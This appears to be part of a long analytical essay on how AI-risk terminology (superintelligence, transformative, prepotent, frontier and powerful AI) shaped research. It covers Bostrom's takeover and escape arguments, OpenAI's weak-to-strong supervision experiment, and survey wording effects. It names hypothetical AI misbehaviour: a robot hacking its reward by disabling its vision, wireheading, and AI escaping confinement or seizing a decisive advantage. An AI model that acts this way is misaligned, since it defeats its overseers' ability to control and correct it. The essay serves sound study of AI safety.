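| Claim about a superintelligence | What the definition supplies | What needs a separate argument |
|---|---|---|
| It will make human inventors unnecessary | It is better at inventing | It can get the equipment and run the experiments quickly |
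| Its goals will conflict with ours | Nothing | It has long-term goals, and its makers got them wrong |
| It will try to acquire resources | It would see how resources help | Taking them is worth the cost and the risk |
| It will take over | It plans better than any person | It outruns governments and other AI systems |
| It will escape from confinement | It is more persuasive than any guard | There is a way out for it to find |

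The philosopher Gregor Betz mapped the argument of Bostrom's book in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017). He lists "Superpower" as a separate premise, that a superintelligence could bring any resources on Earth under its control. He also reconstructs the argument against capability control, that the machine will probably see ways to manipulate the world that its keepers don't. On his map, this leads to the conclusion that only motivation selection has a chance of avoiding disaster.

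Bostrom argues for these premises and spends a whole chapter on how an AI might take over. But they are also the premises that people are most likely to take from the definition without noticing. When somebody proposes a safeguard, others can always answer that a superintelligence would find a way around it. That answer may be correct, but it becomes a bad habit when nobody has to explain how, because then no safeguard could ever be accepted.

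### A god, or just a stronger rival?

Critics were calling this sort of thinking religious before Bostrom's book came out. *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), by the religion scholar Robert Geraci, compares popular books by Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, he argues, people who feel alienated from a flawed world expect a perfect one to replace it, and hope to live there in purified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, this means copying human minds into computers. Geraci also argues that these promises helped researchers gain prestige and funding. The sociologists of expectations make a similar argument about new technologies in general.

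His comparison fits Kurzweil much better than it fits Bostrom, who spends most of his book on how things could go wrong and doesn't think a good outcome, the equivalent of heaven, is assured.

The programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski criticised Bostrom directly in a 2016 talk, "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". He compared belief in superintelligence to a religion whose followers imagine building something that amounts to a god, rather than starting with a belief in one. He also argued that nobody can define intelligence well enough to know whether a machine could maximise it, and that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power. As examples, he said that Stephen Hawking could not have put an unwilling cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the emus in 1932. He also recalled a brilliant roommate who mostly lay around and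 had no wish to take over anything.

The example of Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence alone is enough. But Hawking could have asked someone else to do it, and a machine that can talk to people or pay them could do the same. The example of the brilliant but lazy roommate is less of a problem for Bostrom, because his orthogonality thesis allows for a machine that is both highly intelligent and lazy, though a company presumably couldn't sell one. The resemblance to religion can explain why the idea of superintelligence appeals to people, but it has no bearing on whether the idea is true.

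Still, the religious tone that critics described is present in the writing on superintelligence. Bostrom sorts possible systems into oracles, which answer questions, genies, which carry out one command at a time, sovereigns, which pursue broad aims on their own, and tools, the only one of the four names that sounds like a product. According to *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, he calculates that a civilisation could perform at least 10^85 computational operations with the matter and energy it might eventually reach in space, enough for 10^58 emulated human lives. Other writers went further. To avoid the science-fiction cliché of a malicious machine, Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, invented "a kind of demigod", an android that redesigns itself until it spreads into the material world as a cloud.

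Defenders can reply that the argument for risk does not require a mind nearly as capable as a god. In his preface, Bostrom compares us to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas, even though people are not omnipotent. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl before learning how to tame one. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a patient, unified agent with no opponents appears to need little ability to take over much of the accessible universe. Human intelligence would be enough, as would some skill sets that are strong in only a few narrow areas.

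Participants in the session on decisive advantage argued about the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. Joshua Fox thought it telling that a few hundred men with better technology had twice defeated empires of millions. Others answered that the Spanish also had disease, hostages and large numbers of local allies. Years later, Daniel Kokotajlo added that an AI might have allies too, and might win by advising one side in a human war. The conquests are reasonable evidence that a takeover need not involve anything miraculous, but weaker evidence that intelligence is enough, since smallpox accounted for much of the Spanish success.

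The reply is a sound defence of the claim that a much more capable AI could be very dangerous, but it doesn't cover the book's claims that people will get only one chance and that no confinement can be relied on. Those claims require an AI that almost never makes a mistake it cannot recover from, which is nearer to what the critics mean by godlike. They also do the most to direct research towards getting one machine's goals exactly right in advance.

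### Minds that are brilliant at some things

If superintelligence must cover "practically every field", it arrives only when AI far surpasses the best humans in the last of those fields. Suppose that AI does so at mathematics in year 1, at breaking into computers in year 3, at designing viruses in year 6 and at running a company in year 15. Superintelligence then arrives in year 15, after superhuman hacking has already caused trouble for twelve years.

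AI systems have developed unevenly. On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in storing long-term memories. Neither "superintelligence" nor "below human level" describes such a system well. With the term "superintelligence", it is tempting to ask how far away a system with every superhuman ability is, but people might learn more by asking which of those abilities will come first.

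Bostrom acknowledged that animals and machines already outperform humans at particular tasks, citing bats, calculators and chess programs. But he held that some profound further issues arise only with machines that could "substitute for humans across the board". He was probably right about a permanent takeover by a machine. It is less clear that he was right about other disasters, because a system doesn't need social skills to design a dangerous virus for a human user. The idea of superintelligence didn't prevent him from analysing abilities separately, since his chapter on takeover treats strategy, hacking, persuasion and technological research as distinct "superpowers".

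In *Machine learning futures 6* (2016), a review, the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence complains that a better definition of intelligence would have helped to resolve the book's arguments. He thinks people became intelligent because they needed to model one another and plan together, and he finds it difficult to separate individual from collective intelligence. If he is right, human beings are an odd basis for predicting a mind that gets more and more intelligent by itself.

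Researchers' priorities should also depend on whether an AI's abilities are uneven. If a system is superb at hacking but poor at long-term planning, they should work on better computer security and perhaps close supervision. If it is better than people at everything, those measures seem likely to delay harm at most, and researchers should focus mainly on the theory of its goals.

### MIRI's agenda and its two titles

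In late 2014, a few months after the book came out, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI wrote the research agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. It cited Bostrom's definition at the start and set out much the same three groups of problems that Everitt and colleagues later found in several agendas: reliability, corrigibility and value specification.

One of the reliability problems, *Vingean reflection*, is named after Vinge. It is about how an agent can trust a more intelligent successor when it cannot predict exactly what the successor will do. This problem includes the difficulty with Löb's theorem, which MIRI's researchers had studied at their workshop in November 2012, so at least part of the agenda was older than both Bostrom's book and the agenda's title.

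In 2016, MIRI started a second line of research, on machine learning, and named the first "agent foundations". When the 2014 agenda appeared as a chapter in a 2017 book, it was called *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The title no longer included "superintelligence", but the chapter kept the same three groups of problems.

Like the renaming of the Singularity Institute, this is evidence that the researchers could drop the word without changing their work. But the work on Vingean reflection needed the idea of a machine smarter than its designers, because that was its subject.

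### "Robust and beneficial"

The first large research programme to follow the book used much blander language. In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Hawking, Elon Musk and many leading AI researchers signed it. The letter does not contain the word "superintelligence", though an accompanying list of research priorities discusses it after sections on jobs, the law, autonomous weapons and software verification.

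Musk gave the institute $10 million that month. In July it announced grants totalling about $7 million to 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, provided some of the money. About a quarter of the total went to a centre for AI policy led by Bostrom, which received the largest grant, $1.5 million, and to MIRI, which received $250,000. Other grants paid for work on AI that explains its decisions, on the economic effects of automation and on keeping weapons under human control.

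The book probably influenced the donor, Elon Musk. He recommended it to his followers in August 2014 and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Brundage's *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* mentions endorsements from Musk and Bill Gates, as well as Bostrom's statement that his ideas had gained traction at large technology companies. But Musk was already worried about AI. He had invested in DeepMind before the book appeared, and said he did so partly to keep an eye on the field.

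Musk's money went to a wider range of problems than the control of a superintelligence. The letter's wording may not explain this, because a broad group of researchers had helped to choose the priorities and might have insisted on a broad programme under any name. The wording did let people sign without committing themselves to Bostrom's argument, which must have suited those who doubted it.

### Superalignment

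OpenAI brought back the reference to superintelligence in July 2023, when it named a new team Superalignment. The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, aimed to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured up to then.

In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it used "superintelligence" rather than "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability, and that it chose the harder target because it didn't know how fast the technology would develop. So the company thought the two terms called for different research. Its usual method relied on people judging a model's answers, which works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. The team planned to build a roughly human-level AI researcher and have it do much of the work on aligning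 more powerful systems.

In December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues on the team published an experiment on this problem. Since no superintelligence was available, they moved the whole comparison down a level and let a weak model supervise a strong one. It worked like this:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, which made it a mediocre supervisor.
2. They had this supervisor label new examples, mistakes included.
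3. They trained a much stronger model on those flawed labels.
4. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

They then calculated how much of the gap the strong student had recovered:

recovered share = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor gets 60 per cent of answers right, the well-taught strong model gets 90 and the student gets 75, the recovered share is 15/30, or one half. If the student just copied its supervisor's mistakes, the share would be zero.

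On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. Rewarding GPT-4 during training for being confident in its own answers, even when its supervisor disagreed, raised this to nearly 80 per cent. But on the task closest to OpenAI's real problem, predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the simple method without that reward recovered only about 10 per cent.

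The results were encouraging because the strong model evidently had knowledge that its supervisor could not provide. The team cautioned that a future model might be much better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating those of a small model, in which case it would learn the errors too. GPT-4's training data also included a great deal of human writing about tasks like the ones in the test, whereas a superintelligence might have abilities that no human text describes.

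OpenAI also offered $10 million in grants for outside research on the subject. The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised 20 per cent.

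Leike went to Anthropic and continued to work on weak supervisors and strong models, so this agenda, too, continued after its name fell out of use. Part of it also predated the name. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI had proposed having two AIs debate each other in front of a human judge, to supervise tasks too complicated for people to assess directly. The term "superintelligence" gave the 2023 team a more ambitious target and a deadline. It may also have helped the team get a promise of computing power, but it didn't ensure that the team received that power.

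Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the researchers on the experiment, left OpenAI and then wrote *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), which argues that superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the United States and its allies must therefore stay ahead of China. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the Marine Corps University, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" to help the "Free World" win the race to AGI and survive it. Bostrom had worried that a machine would gain the decisive advantage, and had warned about races between projects. A government that expects to control the machine would see the same advantage as a reason to build it first.

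## Terms proposed as replacements

Between 2016 and 2024, people working on AI risk adopted at least seven new terms for their subject, often because they disliked what "AGI" or "superintelligence" suggested. These changes partly test whether the old terms had influenced what people studied. If they had, people who dropped them should have moved to different problems. Renaming the Singularity Institute barely affected its mathematical research, but that was only one small group, and it changed its name as part of a sale.

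### Three terms from 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote about *accidents*, defining them as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. They chose this framing because public discussion had dwelt on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective, which they thought led to imprecise speculation. They listed Bostrom's institute and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community".

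Their running example is a robot that cleans an office, and they use it to introduce five problems:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it has to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, but it can't keep asking people what belongs to them.
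- Safe exploration: it should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

Some of these problems were old. MIRI had already studied "wireheading", in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal, and reward hacking is a broader version of it. Others had informally discussed side effects as the problem of "low impact agents". Safe exploration and distributional shift, by contrast, already had a large literature in machine learning.

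The bigger change was in method, because "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments that people could run on the systems of 2016. For distributional shift, it suggested training a speech recogniser whose confidence scores stay accurate on noisy or accented speech. The more speculative parts also read like engineering. To prevent side effects, a designer might penalise a robot for any change to the room, but the robot would then also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. Limiting the robot's *empowerment*, a measure of how precisely it can control its surroundings, doesn't quite work either. A button that cuts power to a million homes gives the robot only one bit of control, since it can either press the button or not.

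An accident in this sense occurs only when a system fails to meet its designer's objective, so the definition excludes deliberate misuse. Amodei and colleagues listed abuse, fairness, privacy and economic policy as related topics for others to address. Later work widened the scope again. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts their list of problems with a 2022 agenda that added monitoring and the safety of the wider setting in which people use AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the problems with real cases to look for difficulties that the original categories missed.

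Some readers reintroduced the term AGI. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes AI safety as a field concerned with long-term risks from AGI and presents the five problems as its main topics.

Paul Christiano, another of the paper's six authors, kept the term "AGI" that November but added the adjective "prosaic". *Prosaic AGI* would replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works, and *prosaic alignment* is the task of getting such a system to do what people want. He thought there was a reasonable chance, more than 10 per cent, that people would build AGI this way. Researchers could start work on prosaic alignment immediately, because they already knew roughly what the system would look like.

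Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that people would first need to understand intelligence much better. Christiano answered that strong evidence of this would be valuable, because it would mean that developers had to coordinate instead of hoping for a technical fix. They disagreed about which methods could work, but his worry was still the familiar one that machines would be better at pursuing an easily measured reward than their owners would be at controlling them. He imagined profit-seeking organisations run by AI outcompeting human firms and influencing government policy.

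Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 had declined to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors, was by now preparing to make AI a priority at the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a transition at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted to put aside debates about whether machines would resemble human minds, and to include systems that surpass people in only a few important fields. Since this left a lot to individual judgement, he added a more detailed test. AI would probably qualify if it met any of three conditions:

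1. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
2. It could do the work behind most full-time jobs, or more than half of the world's wages, as of 2016, at a similar cost.
3. It took the form of surveillance, autonomous weapons or another AI-centred technology that drove such a transition itself.

In his companion post, Karnofsky prioritized the risks of misuse and accidents. He also listed economic disruption but expected to focus on it less, because he thought it would probably develop gradually and do less extreme damage, and that more people were already working on it. These were his general criteria for choosing causes, and they would have applied whichever term he used for AI.

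The term "transformative AI" was blander, but it could also mislead people by making the subject sound smaller than its definition implied. Luke Muehlhauser, who had led the Singularity Institute through its renaming before joining Open Philanthropy, reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. He suspected that they were thinking of the "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means a far smaller change. He tried to correct this with charts of human well-being and power through history, in which the original industrial revolution has a far larger effect than the Black Death or either world war. He gave no figures for the misunderstanding, but his report is more believable because it went against his employer's interests.

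### Services instead of an agent

Drexler had regretted giving "gray goo" a memorable name, and his next major coinage, *comprehensive AI services*, was less catchy. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) developed his earlier point that very capable AI need not be one agent with goals of its own.

He argued that AI research and development consists of tasks, such as designing, tuning and testing a network. If AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can automate these too, and each improvement will speed up the next, even if no program rewrites its own code. The result would be a growing collection of services, including services that create new ones, which together could do whatever people expected an AGI to do. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), a set of slides, he wrote that the "C", for "comprehensive", fills the role of the "G", for "general", in AGI.

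He uses translation as an example of how such a service could be safe. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal about physics, history and psychology, but its job would still end with the translated text, so it would have no use for more resources or a longer life.

Drexler devoted a chapter to what could still go wrong. Bad actors could use the services, somebody could use them to build a dangerous agent, and companies could offer products that harm people who enjoy them. Interacting services might also start to behave like an agent that nobody had designed. He was less worried about people handing over important decisions. People have a reason to let machines control tactics in markets and on battlefields, where speed matters, but he argued that strategic decisions have higher stakes, depend less on speed and leave people time to evaluate advice.

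*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, called the ideas important but was sceptical of many of his conclusions. Language models then provided evidence for both sides. Drexler looked back after four years in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* and admitted that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas one language model could translate, summarise and write code. General agents might be easier to build than he had thought, but companies were still adapting general models to particular tasks and connecting them to other software, much as he had predicted.

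He also wrote that equating superintelligence with a superintelligent agent had "skewed the balance of alignment research". This is an insider's direct claim that an idea misdirected the field, though he doesn't measure the effect. He blames treating the two as the same rather than the word "superintelligence", which he kept in his own title.

### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, went further in allowing for many systems. They call transformative AI *prepotent* if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and if no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even by unanimous agreement.

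They explicitly avoided starting from superintelligence, because an AI doesn't need every ability in Bostrom's definition to be dangerous, and because his arguments that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seemed to assume something close to a rational agent. They thought one ability might be enough, such as doing research better than all human scientists together, copying itself too fast for anyone to intervene, or manipulating whole nations. A virus can kill a far more intelligent animal because it only has to get past the immune system.

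Prepotent AI could in principle be harmless, but Critch and Krueger doubt it would be by default. People need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. Most large, unstoppable changes to the planet would therefore probably kill us unless somebody had taken great care to prevent that.

They use "AI system" to mean any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. They sort research by how many people are delegating work and how many systems are doing it. The simplest case is one person with one system, but they expect it to be short-lived because other people will want some control and the owners will want to sell copies. As a warning about what can happen after that, they cite the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, which resulted from competing firms' trading algorithms.

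Of their 29 research directions, 12 concern one person and one system, and the other 17 involve several people, several systems or both. MIRI's 2014 agenda, by contrast, was mostly about getting one agent's goals and reasoning right. None of the other new terms came with such a clear change in the problems studied.

### Frontier AI

The term *frontier AI* was meant for regulators. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by 24 people from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, defines it as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train a *foundation model*, such as a large language model, on broad data and can adapt it to many tasks. The dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control.

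The word "could" matters because a regulator has to act before anyone knows what a new model can do. Anderljung and colleagues suggest using the computing power spent on training as an initial way to identify such models. They avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the European Union was already using it more broadly in its AI Act. Their agenda consists of requirements a government could place on a company, including risk assessments, outside testing, registration and perhaps a licence.

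Their definition deliberately excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones. They cite an experiment in which researchers asked a drug-discovery system for highly toxic molecules and it generated more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They would leave such systems to more targeted laws, and say that any gaps in those laws need urgent attention. This approach is sensible, provided that legislators fill those gaps.

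The name "frontier AI" also suggests a moving standard, which the definition doesn't contain. A model at the frontier this year will be behind it next year without becoming any less capable. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* recommends the term for discussing the most advanced models at a given time, but warns against governing only those models.

Governments adopted the term within months. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the term was central to Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) used it to describe developers who might have to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

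### Superintelligence or "powerful AI"

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its argument on superintelligence, defined much as Bostrom defines it, rather than on AGI, a term Hendrycks considers too ambiguous. It argues that if one country were about to gain sole control of a superintelligence, its rivals would have good reason to sabotage the project by hacking it or even attacking its data centres. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It also recommends that governments keep advanced chips away from terrorists and manufacture more chips at home.

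"Superintelligence" suits this argument because the advantage at stake has to be large enough to justify attacking another country's data centres. An AI that matches a well-educated adult would hardly offer that. But the term may not be any more precise than "AGI". Deterrence depends on states recognising when a rival is getting too close to superintelligence, and they could disagree about that as easily as they disagree about AGI.

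MIRI used the word "superintelligence" in 2014 for an agenda about logic and goals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use it for an agenda about chips, espionage and sabotage, and write that managing AI risk is "not primarily a technical challenge". The word probably did not determine the content of both agendas.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei wrote that he prefers "powerful AI" to "AGI" because "AGI" is imprecise and has picked up too much hype and science fiction. He describes powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do remotely with a computer, and can work by itself for days or weeks. Its owners can also run millions of copies, which may work together or separately.

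Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" includes the number of copies, which is an improvement because definitions of AGI seldom do. However, readers can't infer any of the definition from the name. *Concrete Problems* had already used "powerful AI" in its opening paragraph in 2016 without defining it, and anyone who reads the phrase today may reasonably take it in its ordinary sense. Amodei also summed up his list as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which brings back much of the association with science fiction.

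### One scenario under nine names

Suppose that over fifteen years, thousands of narrow AI systems take over decisions that people used to make, such as setting supermarket prices, approving loans, hiring staff, scheduling ships and buying electricity. Each does what its owner wanted, and none could do another's job. Firms that wait for a person to approve every decision lose business, so people stop checking. Eventually, with no single system in charge, the systems do work that once earned 60 per cent of the world's wages, and nobody can take the decisions back without cutting off food and power.

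*ARCHES* describes a more severe version of this scenario, in which automated companies trade with one another, expand into mining and drilling, and eventually form an economy that doesn't need people. Whether the milder scenario counts as a risk depends heavily on which term is used.

| Term | Does the scenario count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Only as "patchwork AGI" | No single system is general |
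| Superintelligence | Only if the whole counts as a collective one | No single system surpasses people in nearly every field |
| Accident | No | Each system meets its designer's objective |
| Prosaic AGI | Not strictly | The systems are narrow, though Christiano worried about something similar |
| Transformative AI | Yes, but as a lower priority | They do over half of paid work, but the change is gradual |
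| AI services | Yes, but Drexler thought it unlikely | He expected people to keep strategic decisions |
| Prepotent AI | Yes, centrally | The change is enormous and nobody can reverse it |
| Frontier AI | No | The definition excludes narrow models |
| Powerful AI | No | No system is an expert in most fields |

Some of these answers could change under slightly different assumptions. If all the systems were adaptations of one foundation model, that model might count as frontier AI. But a regulator testing it for dangerous capabilities would look for skill with weapons or hacking, and would not be alarmed by its ability to approve loans.

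The term "prepotent" doesn't cover the early years of economic displacement by AI, when people could still agree to reverse it, because prepotent AI is by definition unstoppable. Those years are also the best time to act. Critch and Krueger address this by listing economic displacement separately, as a social condition that makes prepotent AI more likely.

Transformative AI shows that a term's definition can include a problem without anyone making that problem a priority. Karnofsky expected gradual change to give people time to respond. In the scenario, people have that time, but each firm would lose money by using it.

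Conversely, a paper can cover problems that fall outside the term in its title. No system in the scenario is superintelligent by itself, yet *Superintelligence Strategy* includes "erosion of control" among its dangers and has a section on aligning collectives of AI agents.

### Who chose the words

Critch and Krueger chose the word "prepotent" because they already wanted to rely less on the idea of a single agent. Drexler had made his point about agents in 2017, two years before his report on AI services. In both cases, their views probably led to their choice of terms, so the table doesn't show that using "prepotent" would encourage research on many interacting systems.

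The three terms from 2016, "accidents", "prosaic" and "transformative", are closer to one group's change of vocabulary than to three separate tests. Karnofsky said the technical advisers he had talked to most were Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and he called them close friends. All three co-wrote *Concrete Problems* with Christiano, whose approach Karnofsky listed among the promising lines of research. When *Concrete Problems* came out in June, Karnofsky added a link to it in his companion post.

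People who changed terms more than once offer a better comparison. In 2016 Amodei wrote about accidents and left misuse to others. In a January 2026 essay on "powerful AI", he covered terrorism, dictatorship and mass unemployment as well as AI that escapes control. His agenda had become much wider, but he had also become the head of an AI company and the technology had improved enormously, so little of the change can be attributed to the new term.

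Hendrycks switched terms faster, co-writing the strategy paper about superintelligence and then the paper that defines AGI, both in 2025. The technology hardly had time to change between them, and both papers warn about engineered pathogens and cyberattacks on infrastructure. They differ mainly in purpose, since the first is about strategy between states and the second is about measuring abilities. The choice of word seems to have made little difference to the dangers he had in mind. This is only one person, but it is about as close to a controlled comparison as these cases get.

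The definitions of these terms had more effect than their connotations. The definition of "accident" excluded misuse, and the definition of "frontier AI" excluded narrow models. A later research paper can define a term differently, but a definition in a regulation can determine who has to test what. The exclusion of narrow models may therefore matter more than anything the word "frontier" suggests.

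### What people still say

"Frontier AI" has caught on most. By 2026 the term no longer needed explaining, and Amodei titled his proposals for legislation *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "Transformative AI" is now used mainly by funders and forecasters. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still uses it in *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* to describe why it began funding the field. "Powerful AI" remains closely associated with Amodei, partly because it is hard to tell when anyone else is using it in his sense.

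The other terms are mostly no longer used as names, judging by the titles of prominent papers rather than by how often the terms appear. "Reward hacking" and "scalable oversight" are still standard terms, but "accidents" is no longer a common name for the field. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, for example, sorts the same problems into misalignment and mistakes. "Prosaic" became much less useful when nearly everyone began working on the kind of system Christiano had described. Drexler himself now writes about "open agencies".

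Few researchers adopted the term "prepotent", but interest in many interacting AI systems grew. Another group at Google DeepMind took up that subject in December 2025 and used "AGI" in the title of its paper, *Distributional AGI Safety*.

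## What surveys, experiments and fieldwork show about wording

Definitions and titles are evidence of what writers meant by a term, but they reveal little about how readers understood it. Surveys can measure readers' understanding, at least roughly, when researchers ask similar people the same question in different words. The largest surveys about the future of AI did this partly by accident, and their designers avoided the term "AGI".

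### Two questions about nearly the same event

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a survey by the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15 per cent, took part. AI Impacts asked when machines would outperform people at everything, and randomly gave each respondent one of two versions of the question.

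- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, which means that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both versions included instructions to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage.

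The dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) should almost coincide. An occupation is either one large task or a bundle of smaller ones. Machines that can do every task should be able to do it in either case, unless combining the smaller tasks is somehow not a task. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, and it might come slightly earlier, since some tasks are not part of any occupation. The last sentence of the FAOL question even used "the task" to mean an occupation.

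Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2047, and full automation of labour a 50 per cent chance by 2116. Earlier rounds of the survey showed a similar gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers, or 21 per cent of those invited, responded to the first round in 2016.

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
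|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, and the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. The difference between the two wordings in 2023 was five times as large as that shift.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. A former AI Impacts employee reviewed the possible explanations in the LessWrong post *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* and found none completely satisfactory.

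- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who expects a catastrophe would therefore give a later date for FAOL. But the catastrophe would have to cost decades, and most respondents probably didn't read that closely.
- "Full automation of labor" sounds like something that happens to an economy, so respondents may have predicted adoption despite the instruction. If so, they expect employers to go on hiring people for more than 50 years after machines could do every job better and more cheaply.
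- "Task" may suggest something narrow and well specified, or purely mental. Jobs also involve physical work and vague responsibilities.
- Respondents may have taken the examples they had just seen as typical. People in the HLMI group had first dated four tasks from a list of 39, which included folding laundry and assembling Lego. People in the FAOL group had first dated four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to go.

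A reader of the post added that automating every job would include automating the jobs of chief executives and politicians. On this view, full automation of labor (FAOL) amounts to an AI takeover, and some respondents predicted a distant date for it because they didn't want to admit it was possible.

The former employee's best guess is that people understood "task" differently. The effect of the example tasks would be the easiest to check, because each person saw four chosen at random and the anonymised data are public. If people who saw hard tasks gave later dates for HLMI, the examples had influenced what they took "every task" to mean.

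*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), also provides a small piece of evidence for the adoption theory. It describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which is the reading the survey told people to avoid. Language models drafted most of the report and people checked the facts, so both apparently missed the misreading.

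The figure of 69 years overstates the disagreement somewhat. At the 10 per cent level the two dates were only ten years apart, 2027 and 2037. Grace and colleagues found the dates by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. This method can turn a small change of opinion into a large change of date. Suppose 51 of 100 respondents are certain something will happen within 50 years, and the other 49 are certain it will take 300. The averaged curve passes 50 per cent within 50 years. If two people move from the first group to the second, the date jumps to year 300. Real answers were less extreme, but the method may partly explain why the FAOL date changes by decades between rounds.

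The format of the question also affected the answers. Half of the respondents named the years by which they expected a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For HLMI, the first group's 50 per cent date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Because the fixed dates usually went no further than 50 years ahead, a date as late as 2116 is an extrapolation for the second group.

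Most people who cite these surveys give only the HLMI date. That choice matters because a funder who accepts the 2047 date has a reason to pay for safety research now, while one who accepts 2116 could reasonably wait. One analyst combined both sets of answers and got 2073.

### Questions on which wording hardly mattered

Wording does not affect researchers' answers on every subject. Grace and colleagues used three versions of a question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. One was about AI advances in general, one only about people's inability to control advanced AI, and one about the next hundred years. The median answer was always 5 or 10 per cent. At least a 10 per cent chance was given by 51 per cent of those asked about loss of control and 47 per cent of those asked the general version. This is slightly inconsistent, because the general version includes loss of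 control, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Grace and colleagues also asked how much society should prioritise "AI safety research", which they defined as research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI. All respondents saw four examples of such research, and half also saw a fifth, about bias in AI systems. Overall, 70 per cent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. The fifth example slightly broadened the idea of safety but made no difference to the answers. However, adding one example to four is a weak manipulation, and respondents could favour a higher priority without giving anything up.

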